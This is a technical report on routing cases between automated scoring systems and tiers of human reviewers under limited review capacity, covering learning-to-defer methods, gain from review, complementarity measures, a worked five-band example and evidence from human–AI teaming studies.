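# Routing cases between automated scoring and expert reviewers when review time is limited

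## The routing problem and the parts of a review system

Many services have far more cases than their staff can review. A case is a single item that needs a decision, such as a scan, a post, a card payment or an answer from a chatbot. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Hospitals, social platforms and banks can have an automated system score every case and have people review a small share. Routing means choosing which cases people review and who reviews each one.

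A decision is automatic if the system's output stands without human review. Otherwise, the decision falls to a specialist, who is a trained reviewer at the first human tier, or to a senior reviewer one tier up, who is scarcer and usually more accurate. Escalation means passing a case up a tier, from the system to a specialist or from a specialist to a senior reviewer. Job titles vary. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes diabetic eye screening in which trained non-medical graders read the photographs first, positive or uncertain ones get a second grading, and ophthalmologists settle disagreements and complex findings. This report counts those graders as specialists, although they are not doctors.

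### A skin lesion and a bullying post

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes a service in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for patients with suspected skin cancer. A program called DERM assessed each lesion and could mark the case for discharge or urgent referral. Cases marked for discharge went within 48 hours to a consultant dermatologist for a second read. The consultant had the clinical notes and smartphone photographs, but not the DSLR images, and could agree with the discharge or overturn it. Overturned cases went to a hospital dermatologist, who also had the DSLR images where they existed. Urgent cases went straight to the hospital consultant for a diagnosis and final recommendation. The service included the second read even though the device's regulatory class did not require it.

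*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, an audit at one NHS trust, reports that the AI assessed 1,230 lesions in the three months from November 2024. Of these, 711 went directly to an in-person dermatologist, and an independent dermatologist first reviewed the other 519. That review kept 274 patients out of the in-person clinic.

Neither service sent any patient home based on the software alone. Mammography research has estimated the effect of fully automatic decisions. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that, under the usual European protocol, two radiologists read every examination, and those flagged by at least one of them go to consensus or arbitration. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 Norwegian examinations to estimate what would have happened if nobody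 had read those with an AI score of 1 to 5. Reading volume would have fallen by 55.4%, and 15 of the 688 screen-detected cancers would have been classified as negative.

Content moderation relies on automatic decisions. Meta's software checks posts against the company's rules and removes many violations before anyone sees them. Bullying is harder for software to detect because it often depends on how two people know each other. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, a comment reported as bullying goes to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, who can escalate it to subject matter experts on the Global Operations or Content Policy teams. Meta ranks posts for review by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to violate the rules, rather than by order of arrival.

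The same post may be decided automatically or sent to a human reviewer, depending on company policy at the time. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that the company would remove more content automatically when a violation was extremely likely, freeing reviewers for higher-impact work. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). In March 2026 Meta said it would hand more enforcement to newer AI systems and rely less on outside vendors, while people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement (Meta, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025 (*Meta employees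 warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). Meta says its tests show that the models make fewer errors than human reviewers, but some employees say the models still remove harmless posts.

### Risk, calibration and capacity

A risk score is the system's estimate of how likely its decision on a case is to be wrong. For a classifier that assigns probabilities to the possible answers, the natural risk score is one minus the probability of the most likely answer (Wang and Rachev, 2026, *Operating Imperfect AI*).

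Moderation software typically estimates how harmful a post is or how likely it is to break a rule. This is easy to confuse with the risk score, which is the chance that the system's decision is wrong. The risk score is 3% if the system removes a post with a 97% chance of violating, and also 3% if it leaves up a post with a 3% chance of violating. Risk is highest when the chance of violating is 50%. This is why, as Lykouris and Weng report, platforms commonly use two thresholds. They remove posts above the upper one, leave up those below the lower one and send the ones in between to reviewers.

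A risk score is calibrated if cases with a score of 10% turn out wrong 10% of the time, and likewise at every other value. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so checking it takes a batch of cases with known answers. The Norwegian scores rank examinations but don't give an error rate. In the range from 1 to 5, there were 15 missed cancers in 55,150 examinations, or about one in 3,700, leaving out any cancers that surfaced after screening. A service can weigh that rate against the cost of a reading, which is hard to do with only a score of 4 out of 10.

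Capacity is the number of reviews, or hours of review, that a tier can supply in a period. Measuring it is more complicated than counting staff. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a simulation of Facebook's review operation, calculated capacity from reviewers' login and logout times, then corrected for inactive periods, because reviewers were productive for fewer hours than they worked. A single review could take a few seconds or many minutes. Reviewers could also work only on posts that matched their skills, so a free hour from someone who reads only Portuguese would add no capacity for the Turkish queue.

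### Gain from review

A high risk score is a reason to worry about a case, but it does not establish that a review would help. The reviewer might do no better. The quantity that matters is the gain from review, the expected loss avoided when a given reviewer decides the case instead of the automated system. Write $L_{\text{sys}}(x)$ for the expected loss if the system decides case $x$, and $L_r(x)$ for the expected loss if reviewer $r$ does. Then

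$$G_r(x) = L_{\text{sys}}(x) - L_r(x).$$

Loss here means the harm a wrong decision does. On a platform, that harm grows with the severity of a post and the number of people who see it, which explains two of Meta's three ranking factors. When every error does the same harm, the formula reduces to the system's error rate minus the reviewer's.

The gain from sending a case to a reviewer can be negative. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a program for detecting melanoma that is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The program's uncertainty about these cases is justified, but handing them to the doctor makes errors more likely. The gain also depends on the reviewer, so the same case can have a negative gain with a specialist and a positive one with a senior reviewer.

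The same quantity has other names in the research literature. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) ranks cases by a "triage score", the gain with its sign reversed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) uses a "contextual reward gap", the difference in expected performance between two decision-makers on the same kind of case.

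### From abstaining to deferring

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. In the usual formulation, an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a constant penalty $c$ between 0 and 1. The best rule is then to abstain when the risk score exceeds $c$, which means answering only when confidence is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, the classifier abstains on every case that it has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. The rule does not depend on what happens to a case after the classifier abstains.

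Madras and colleagues proposed an approach they called learning to defer, whose objective replaces the constant with the reviewer's own loss on the case. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of error and the reviewer a 40% chance. Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ sends the case to the reviewer, whereas learning to defer leaves it with the system. They also proved that the older method is a special case, because the two objectives coincide for suitable values of the charges when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

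Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a form that later work took up, with a method for learning the rule from samples of an expert's past decisions. When all errors cost the same, their optimal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also allow an extra charge $c(x)$ for consulting the expert, which may vary from case to case. The rule then becomes

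$$\text{defer if } G_r(x) \ge c(x).$$

Later papers often use a constant penalty for consulting the expert. In *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for instance, the total penalty for deferring can be a fixed $\beta$ for every query, plus a weight $\alpha$ if the expert errs.

The basic form of learning to defer adds no penalty for using the reviewer's time, and the common extension adds a fixed penalty for each case deferred. Neither version limits how many cases go to the reviewer.

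### Why a fixed charge misdescribes a fixed team

A fixed price per review makes sense if a service buys reviews one at a time from a large outside pool, as on a crowdsourcing site. Twice as many reviews cost twice as much, and there are always more to buy. A hospital department or a fraud team, however, has a fixed number of people and hours, and it pays them whether or not cases arrive. Reviewing one case takes time from another, which then waits longer or gets no review.

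Take a team that can do 800 reviews a week, and suppose its manager has picked a charge $c$ that exactly 800 cases clear in an ordinary week. Then a wave of scams arrives and 1,600 cases clear it. The rule sends all 1,600 to the team, and contains nothing to pick out the 800 that deserve the available time. In a quiet week only 400 clear it, and half the team's time goes unused while cases with a smaller but positive gain pass through on automatic decisions. The charge that would fill the team's hours without overfilling them depends on what else came in that week. (That charge is the shadow price, the loss that one more unit of capacity would avoid.)

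Facebook faced something like the busy week in March 2020, when it warned that it was short of moderators and that some posts flagged by users would get no human review. More than three years later, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that the company was still not fully reviewing everything users flagged.

Wang and Rachev make the general argument forcefully: for a fixed team, each extra case delays the ones behind it, so the true cost of a review rises and falls with the backlog. They are less reliable on the history. They list Raghu and colleagues among those who assume a fixed cost per query, but that paper contains an explicit budget. It divides the cases into a set $S$ for the algorithm and a set $T$ for people, and minimises

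$$\sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B,$$

where $g(x)$ is the algorithm's loss on a case, $f(x, k_x)$ is the human loss after $k_x$ units of effort, and $B$ is the total effort available. A unit might be one doctor's opinion or a stretch of a doctor's time. On photographs of the retina, doctors alone made about 5.5% errors and the algorithm alone 4%; dividing the cases between them brought the rate to roughly 3.5%. Part of that improvement came from giving the remaining cases more doctors each, which only a model with a budget would suggest.

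A single budget is still too coarse when reviewers differ. Wu and colleagues separate a cap on total spending from a cap on each person's workload. In their example, a radiology department's most senior radiologist cannot take every scan, however good she is. A service with specialists and senior reviewers therefore needs a separate limit for each tier, because spare hours in one cannot cover a shortage in the other.

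### A worked example

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 cases a week. It uses a calibrated risk score to sort them into five bands, from A, where the automated system is nearly always right, to E, where it does little better than chance. The service has estimated an error rate for each kind of decision-maker in each band from past cases with known answers.

| Band | Cases per week | System error rate | Specialist error rate | Senior reviewer error rate |
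|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| B | 2,500 | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| C | 1,000 | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| D | 400 | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| E | 100 | 45% | 30% | 10% |

All errors count equally, and every review takes one slot. The specialists have 800 slots a week and the senior reviewers have 100, so people can review at most 9% of the cases.

With no human review, the expected number of errors in a band is the number of cases times the system's error rate in that band. Band A yields 6,000 × 0.01 = 60 errors, B yields 100, C 150, D 120 and E 45. The total is 475 a week, or 4.75% of all cases. Band A produces more errors than band E, even though its error rate is far lower, because it has sixty times as many cases.

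The gain from review is the system's error rate minus the reviewer's. In band D, the gain from specialist review is 30% − 12% = 18 percentage points, so a hundred specialist reviews there would avoid 18 errors on average.

| Band | System errors per week | Gain per 100 specialist reviews | Gain per 100 senior reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 100 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 150 | +7 | +10 |
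| D | 120 | +18 | +24 |
| E | 45 | +15 | +35 |

In band A, review by either tier increases errors; if specialists reviewed all 6,000 cases, errors would rise from 60 to 180. In band B, a specialist's review doesn't change the number of errors on average. The system errs most often in band E, but a specialist's review reduces errors more in band D because the cases in E are hard for specialists too.

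## Check whether reviewers and the automated system can improve on each other

In the worked example, assigning each band of cases to either specialists or the system, whichever makes fewer errors in it, results in 318 errors a week and takes only 1,500 reviews. If specialists decided all 10,000 cases, they would make 438 errors, and the system alone would make 475. Comparing only those two totals might lead the service to overestimate how many specialists it needs.

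### Measuring complementarity on pilot cases

Figures like these come from a pilot. The service draws a sample of cases, has the system and the reviewers decide each one separately, and compares both sets of decisions with the right answers. Reviewers must not see the system's output, or their error rate will partly reflect the system's. The right answers must also come from an independent source, such as a biopsy or a confirmed fraud report. If the reviewers' own majority verdict is used instead, the pilot will understate their error rate.

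Write $\bar L_{\text{sys}}$ for the system's average loss over the pilot cases, $\bar L_r$ for the reviewers' and $\bar L_{\text{team}}$ for the combined system's. Complementarity means that the combined system does better than the best of its parts working alone. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, gives the usual measure for two decision-makers, which compares the team's loss with the lower of the two separate losses:

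$$\text{complementarity gain} = \min\{\bar L_{\text{sys}},\ \bar L_r\} - \bar L_{\text{team}}.$$

Augmentation is a weaker standard, because it asks only whether the combined system beats people working alone:

$$\text{augmentation} = \bar L_r - \bar L_{\text{team}}.$$

A service can also estimate what routing could achieve before it builds anything. The best possible split sends each case to whoever has the lower expected loss on it, so over $n$ pilot cases its average loss is

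$$\bar L_{\text{split}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{L_{\text{sys}}(x_i),\ L_r(x_i)\}.$$

The expected losses in this formula depend only on what the service knows before anyone decides the case, which in the example is the band.

| Band | System alone | Specialists alone | Best split | Who decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 60 | 180 | 60 | System |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | System |
| C | 150 | 80 | 80 | Specialists |
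| D | 120 | 48 | 48 | Specialists |
| E | 45 | 30 | 30 | Specialists |
| Total errors | 475 | 438 | 318 | |

Specialists and the system make the same number of errors in band B, so leaving it to the system saves 2,500 reviews. The split makes 318 errors a week, compared with 438 for specialists alone. The complementarity gain, measured against the better of the two working alone, is therefore 120 errors a week. Augmentation, measured against specialists alone, is also 120 because specialists make fewer errors than the system. Compared with the system alone, the split avoids 157 errors a week.

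The service cannot run this split, which needs 1,500 specialist slots, because it has only 800. It couldn't have specialists decide every case either. The figure of 120 measures how much the strengths of the specialists and the automated system differ, and a service that finds a figure near zero can stop before spending money on a routing system.

### Each side must be better on some cases

A little algebra shows where the gain comes from. Let $R$ be the total loss that reviewers would avoid on the cases where they are better than the system, and $S$ the total loss that the system would avoid on the cases where it is better than they are. Moving from the system alone to the best split saves $R$. Moving from reviewers alone to the best split saves $S$. The better part is the one with less to save, so

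$$\text{gain of the best split over the better part} = \min\{R, S\}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 70 + 72 + 15 = 157 errors, from bands C, D and E. $S$ is the 120 errors that the system avoids in band A. The gain is the smaller of the two, 120 errors.

If one side is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, $R$ or $S$ is zero and routing gains nothing, however accurate the two are. Ferrario reports that Donahue and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 for systems that may blend two judgements as well as choose between them, assuming that the blended loss on each type of case lies between the two separate losses. They also showed that there is no gain if each side's error rate is constant across types of case, since one side is then at least as good as the other throughout.

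All of the gain in the example depends on band A, the easy cases. In a pilot confined to bands C, D and E, specialists would outperform the automated system in all three, and the measured complementarity gain would be zero. This mistake is easy to make because people want to study hard cases.

Easy cases also need a larger sample. Suppose the system's errors and the specialists' errors are independent within each band. In 100 pilot cases from band D, the system should make about 18 more errors than the specialists, with a standard error of about 6, so the difference will usually be clear. In 400 cases from band A, the specialists should make about 8 more errors than the system, with a standard error of about 4, so a pilot of that size could easily miss the difference.

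Chance can also make a split look better than it is. If the service assigns each band to whichever made fewer errors there, the reviewers or the automated system, and then counts errors on the same cases, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Choosing the split on half of the pilot cases and counting errors on the other half removes this bias.

### More than two decision-makers

The measure extends to any number of decision-makers. Ferrario replaces the lower of two average losses with the lowest of $N$:

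$$\min_{1 \le j \le N} \bar L_j - \bar L_{\text{team}}.$$

The best split between the system and specialists results in 318 errors on the week's cases, fewer than either would make alone. Adding senior reviewers to the example changes the answer, because they would make 120 + 75 + 50 + 24 + 10 = 279 errors working alone. The best split among all three leaves band A to the system and everything else to seniors, for 219 errors and a complementarity gain of 60.

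That split uses 4,000 senior reviews a week and no specialists, because seniors are more accurate than specialists in every band. Specialists are useful only because senior time is limited to 100 slots. Accuracy alone cannot show the value of a second tier, which depends on how many reviews each tier can supply.

### Correlated errors and combined judgements

Under routing, one decision-maker settles each case. Other designs, such as double reading in European mammography, combine two judgements on the same case. How well these designs work depends heavily on whether the two decision-makers make mistakes on the same cases.

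Let $e_{\text{sys}}$ and $e_r$ be the two error rates and $\rho$ the correlation between the two sides' errors. The chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_{\text{sys}}e_r + \rho\sqrt{e_{\text{sys}}(1-e_{\text{sys}})\,e_r(1-e_r)}.$$

If the reviewer and the automated system each err on 20% of cases, both are wrong on 4% of cases when the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0$, on 12% when $\rho = 0.5$ and on 20% when $\rho = 1$. With two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, so comparing their answers can't reveal these errors. A rule that picks one of the two answers will get at least these cases wrong.

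In the example, the formula gives a minimum of about 46 errors a week if the reviewers' and the system's errors are independent within each band. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the minimum is 318, because whichever is more accurate in a band errs only on cases the other also gets wrong. The best split makes 318 errors either way, because it chooses by band and never compares the two answers to a case. Combining judgements could therefore make far fewer errors than routing when errors are independent, but this would require a human judgement on all 10,000 cases and a nearly infallible way to tell which answer is right when the two disagree.

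This floor is the two-member version of a stricter benchmark that Ferrario prefers for high-stakes work, which compares the team with the best answer any member gave on each case. He proves that a system that selects among its members' answers can never beat this benchmark, because the selected answer is one of theirs and its loss cannot be lower than the lowest among them. Routing is a form of selection, so it can at best tie. It is better to treat the benchmark as a lower limit on errors than as evidence against routing, and to use the better member working alone as the standard to beat.

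Medical diagnosis provides evidence that people and machines make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the group's diagnoses. The researchers attribute this to people and models making systematically different errors. The cases were written descriptions, whereas information in a clinic comes in messier forms.

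### A proposed threshold for error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found the exact level of correlation above which combining judgements cannot help. If they are right, a service could measure this correlation, $\rho$, in a pilot and know whether to go on. Their model assumes a task with two possible answers. Each side sees evidence with normally distributed noise, which has the same spread whichever answer is true, and reports an answer with a confidence level. The combining rule may use only those answers and confidence levels.

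For two sides with equal accuracy $a$, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{a^2}{1-a}.$$

They describe the formula as accurate when $a$ is near 50%, where it gives a threshold of about 0.5. They then illustrate it with two sides that are 80% accurate and give the threshold as 0.8, but the formula gives 3.2. No correlation can exceed 1, so at that accuracy the formula does not rule out any correlation.

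The formula for the best team's accuracy is also wrong. If the reviewers and the automated system are each 80% accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, it gives 97.7%. But both would be wrong on 4% of cases, so even a rule that always picked the right side in a disagreement would reach only 96%. Under the model's assumptions, the best rule adds up the evidence from both sides and reaches about 88%.

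The impossibility claim also fails in the simplest case. Suppose the two sides are equally accurate and their noise is jointly normal with correlation $r$. Averaging their evidence multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. This is greater than 1 for every $r$ below 1, so some gain is always possible, though it becomes tiny as $r$ approaches 1.

A service has good reason to prefer reviewers and systems that err on different cases. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 percentage points when the correlation between their errors was below the published threshold. Above it, the average gain was 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Still, a service should not cancel a project just because the correlation is above that threshold.

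### What experiments have found

The largest body of evidence concerns people who receive advice from an AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

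Compared with the better of the two parts, the combinations scored −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better. Compared with people alone, the combinations scored +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The combinations therefore showed augmentation (they beat people alone) but not complementarity (beating both people alone and AI alone), which Vaccaro and colleagues call "human–AI synergy".

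Results varied widely around this average, partly depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = +0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). The effect also differed by task, from −0.27 for choosing among fixed options to +0.19 for creating open-ended content, although the latter estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference.

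The meta-analysis discusses two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show the pattern. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and participants who saw its answers were right 69% of the time. On photographs of birds, participants were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

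These results are weaker evidence about routing than they first appear, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Much of the loss may therefore come from people following bad advice or rejecting good advice. In a routing system, reviewers can't overrule automatic decisions on cases they never see. With the hotel reviews, a router could have left every case to the AI and kept its 73%. The best split of cases can never do worse than the AI or the reviewers alone, because giving every case to the better of the two is itself a possible split. A real router can still do worse if it misjudges which is better or runs out of reviewers.

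Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, the arrangement closest to routing. Their four effect sizes averaged +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the arrangement helps or hurts. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro nevertheless concluded that it can be worthwhile to leave some tasks wholly to people and others wholly to AI.

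The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. Augmentation, the gain over humans working alone, was +0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. Only 171 of these included a measurement of the AI alone, and on those the combinations scored −0.35 against the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.52 to −0.18), so the shortfall remained even with better models.

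This time, dividing the labour was associated with better results on both measures. This is only weak evidence for routing, because the authors tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

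#### Feedback and learning

A different objection to the 2024 result is that participants had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten included conditions with feedback.

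Complementarity averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues present the link as a correlation that needs testing.

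If their explanation is right, people who receive advice must learn for themselves when the AI is likely to be wrong. In a routed service, the router predicts this instead, using feedback from the pilot. Reviewers don't have to work out the system's weak spots from 30 examples, but the service still has to find out the right answers to enough cases.

#### An experiment in which people added value

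*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that people improved the results of an automated ordering pipeline. In the 2026 study, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock over many periods with uncertain demand and deliveries. A standard ordering formula fed its recommendation to a language model, which could change it. Without people, this pipeline earned a normalised reward of 0.482. When participants saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and made the final decision, the reward was 0.534, about 11% higher.

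The experiment's human baseline was participants who had only the formula's recommendation, and they scored 0.466. The experiment did not measure people working without any aid. The form of involvement also mattered. When the model placed the orders and participants could only offer strategic guidance every four periods, the reward was 0.464, no better than the model's result alone. Participants helped most when the model misinterpreted the situation, for instance when it did not detect that an order had been lost.

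An average gain might arise even if no one beats both the AI and their own unaided score, because weak players could copy the AI while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated a minimum share of participants who did better with the AI than either could do alone. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of people exceed some score above the AI's own with its help, and 30% of a comparable group exceed it without help, then the help must have lifted at least 40% of people above that score. In the experiment, the minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the version of the game.

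This evidence is still limited to advice given to a human decision-maker, in a classroom, on three versions of one game. But it does show that the negative averages in the meta-analyses don't hold in every case. People could contribute because they noticed events that the model missed, which is the condition that $R$ expresses for routing.

### As systems overtake people

Improving the automated system can raise or lower the complementarity gain. When the system's total advantage $S$ is smaller than the reviewers' total $R$, the gain equals $S$, so a better system raises it. If the example's system had erred on 2% of band A instead of 1%, $S$ and the gain would both have been 60 instead of 120. Once the system is better than the reviewers overall, the gain equals $R$, which shrinks as the system improves further.

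In the table below, the example's cases stay in the same bands, the system's error rate falls by the same proportion in every band, and the specialists' error rates don't change.

| System's error rates | System alone | Specialists alone | Best split | Complementarity gain | Augmentation | Reviews in the split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As given | 475 | 438 | 318 | 120 | 120 | 1,500 |
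| Halved | 237.5 | 438 | 225.5 | 12 | 212.5 | 400 |
| Quartered | 118.75 | 438 | 118.75 | 0 | 319.25 | 0 |

When the system's errors halve, specialists remain better than the system only in band D, and the complementarity gain drops by nine-tenths even though the service makes fewer errors. When the system's errors halve again, specialists are no longer better in any band. Seniors would still be slightly better in bands D and E, where 500 of their reviews would avoid about seven errors a week.

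Augmentation moves the other way. It is highest in the last row, where no person reviews anything and the combined system is just the machine. A service that reports only augmentation could therefore present full automation as successful human–AI teamwork. In the experiments covered by both meta-analyses, combinations likewise improved most on people alone where the AI was stronger than the people.

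A complementarity gain of zero is not enough reason to stop human review. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that the measure compares totals over a whole dataset, so it can hide a failure in one group of patients or customers. For example, a risk band may mix cases in a common language, where the system is now more accurate than the reviewers, with cases in a rare language, where it is not. Splitting the pilot results by language would show a gain that the band average hides, if the pilot includes enough cases in the rare language.

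The choice of loss can matter just as much. Suppose that in 100 cases from band D, the improved system misses 6 dangerous cases and raises 1.5 false alarms on average, while specialists miss 2 and raise 10 false alarms. The system makes fewer errors, 7.5 against 12. But if a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the system's loss is 31.5 and the specialists' is 20, so the band should still go to specialists.

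Ferrario and colleagues also object that the measure ignores the cost of achieving the gain and can only be calculated in retrospect, because it needs the right answers. Both objections affect how long a pilot stays useful. The halved system in the table needs specialists for 400 cases a week instead of 1,500, so a service that kept the old split would be paying for 1,100 reviews a week that now slightly increase its errors. A new version of the system therefore needs a new pilot, in which people and the system again decide the same cases separately.

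## Estimate what a review would add to each case

Suppose holidays cut the specialists in the worked example from 800 slots to 400 for a week. If the service ranks cases by gain from review, all 400 slots go to band D, and the reviews avoid 72 errors. If it reviews the riskiest cases first, it covers all 100 cases in band E and 300 from band D, which avoids 15 + 54 = 69 errors. A review avoids fewer errors on average in band E because the specialists, like the system, make more errors there.

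The difference of three errors a week is small, and it disappears with 500 slots because both rankings then select every case in D and E. It grows if specialists also do poorly on the hardest cases. If they erred on 50% of band E instead of 30%, the first 100 reviews under risk ranking would add five errors, and risk ranking would avoid 49 errors over the week, compared with 72 under the other ranking.

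### When ranking by risk is good enough

If a reviewer errs equally often on every case, the gain from review is the risk score minus a constant, so ranking cases by risk gives the same order as ranking them by gain. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) makes this point about cascades, in which one model passes hard cases to a second. More generally, the rankings agree whenever gain rises with risk. In the example, the gain from senior review rises with risk in every band, so ranking by risk works for senior reviewers. It gives the wrong order for specialists looking at the same cases.

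In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), the best policy automated the cases on which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Risk ranking could produce the same division of cases.

A more elaborate ranking helps only if something known before the review predicts the reviewer's errors. If nothing does, the best estimate of the reviewer's error rate is the same for every case, and the learned rule simply ranks cases by risk. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* lists this as one of the conditions under which a learned rule offers no benefit.

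Raghu and colleagues found that reviewers' errors on retinal photographs were predictable enough to be useful. Their simplest ranking used only the algorithm's uncertainty, $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is its estimated probability of disease. This ranking beat full automation, partly because the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs. A ranking based on separate predictions of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error did better. A ranking that used the doctors' actual errors, which no service would know in advance, did much better still, so the predictions could be improved considerably.

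### From a risk score to a gain

The service first calibrates the risk score. It takes cases with known answers that were not used to train the system, groups them by raw score and calculates the error rate in each group. If the system errs on 30% of the cases with a raw score near 15%, the service replaces 15% with 30%. With enough cases, it can fit a smooth rising curve instead of using group averages. It should also check calibration separately for each main type of case, such as each language or scanner model.

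The next step is to fit a model on the pilot data that predicts whether the reviewer will be wrong on the same case. The model uses only what the service knows before the review: the risk score, type of case, language and image quality. In the worked example, it uses only the band. Few services have enough decisions from each reviewer to fit individual models, so starting with one model per tier is usually safer.

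A review can correct an error, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Write $p(x)$ for the calibrated risk, $k_r(x)$ for the chance that reviewer $r$ is right when the system is wrong, and $b_r(x)$ for the chance that the reviewer is wrong when the system is right. When all errors do equal harm,

$$G_r(x) = p(x)\,k_r(x) - \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\,b_r(x).$$

If the system and the specialists err independently in band D, specialists correct 0.30 × 0.88 = 26.4% of cases and spoil 0.70 × 0.12 = 8.4%, a net gain of 18 percentage points. In band A they correct about 1% and spoil about 3%. A review helps only if the odds that the system is wrong, $p/(1-p)$, exceed $b_r/k_r$. A reviewer who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers is therefore worth consulting only when the system's risk of error is above about 6%. *Optimal Integration*, a theoretical paper on decisions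 that pass through several layers, rates each decision-maker similarly, by how well it corrects errors relative to the new errors it introduces.

This decomposition is also useful when data on reviewers are incomplete. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to give that expert. Training data may show the effect of the extra information on only some cases, so they pick a reference expert whose errors are known for every case. They then estimate each option's error rate separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. In their illustration, the reference fails on 20% of cases, and the option errs on 10% of cases when the reference succeeds and on 60% when it fails. The option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. In a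 review service, the automated system could serve as the reference. A reviewer with those figures would correct 8% of cases and introduce errors in another 8%, for a gain of zero.

A pilot with 100 cases from band D is usually enough to show that specialists improve on the system there. To rank D above E, the pilot would need about 3,400 cases from each band, so that the difference between the two gains equals two standard errors. Band E supplies 100 cases a week, so collecting them would take about 34 weeks. The larger pilot isn't worth running, because choosing the wrong band adds at most three errors a week.

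### Severity and review time

So far, the gain is measured in errors. To convert it to loss, the service multiplies it by the harm an error on this case would do. This works if every possible error on the case would do the same harm. Otherwise, the service has to weight misses and false alarms separately before subtracting, as in the earlier example from band D.

Dividing by the expected review time gives the loss avoided per minute of review. The four hypothetical cases below use the specialists' error rates from bands E, D and C.

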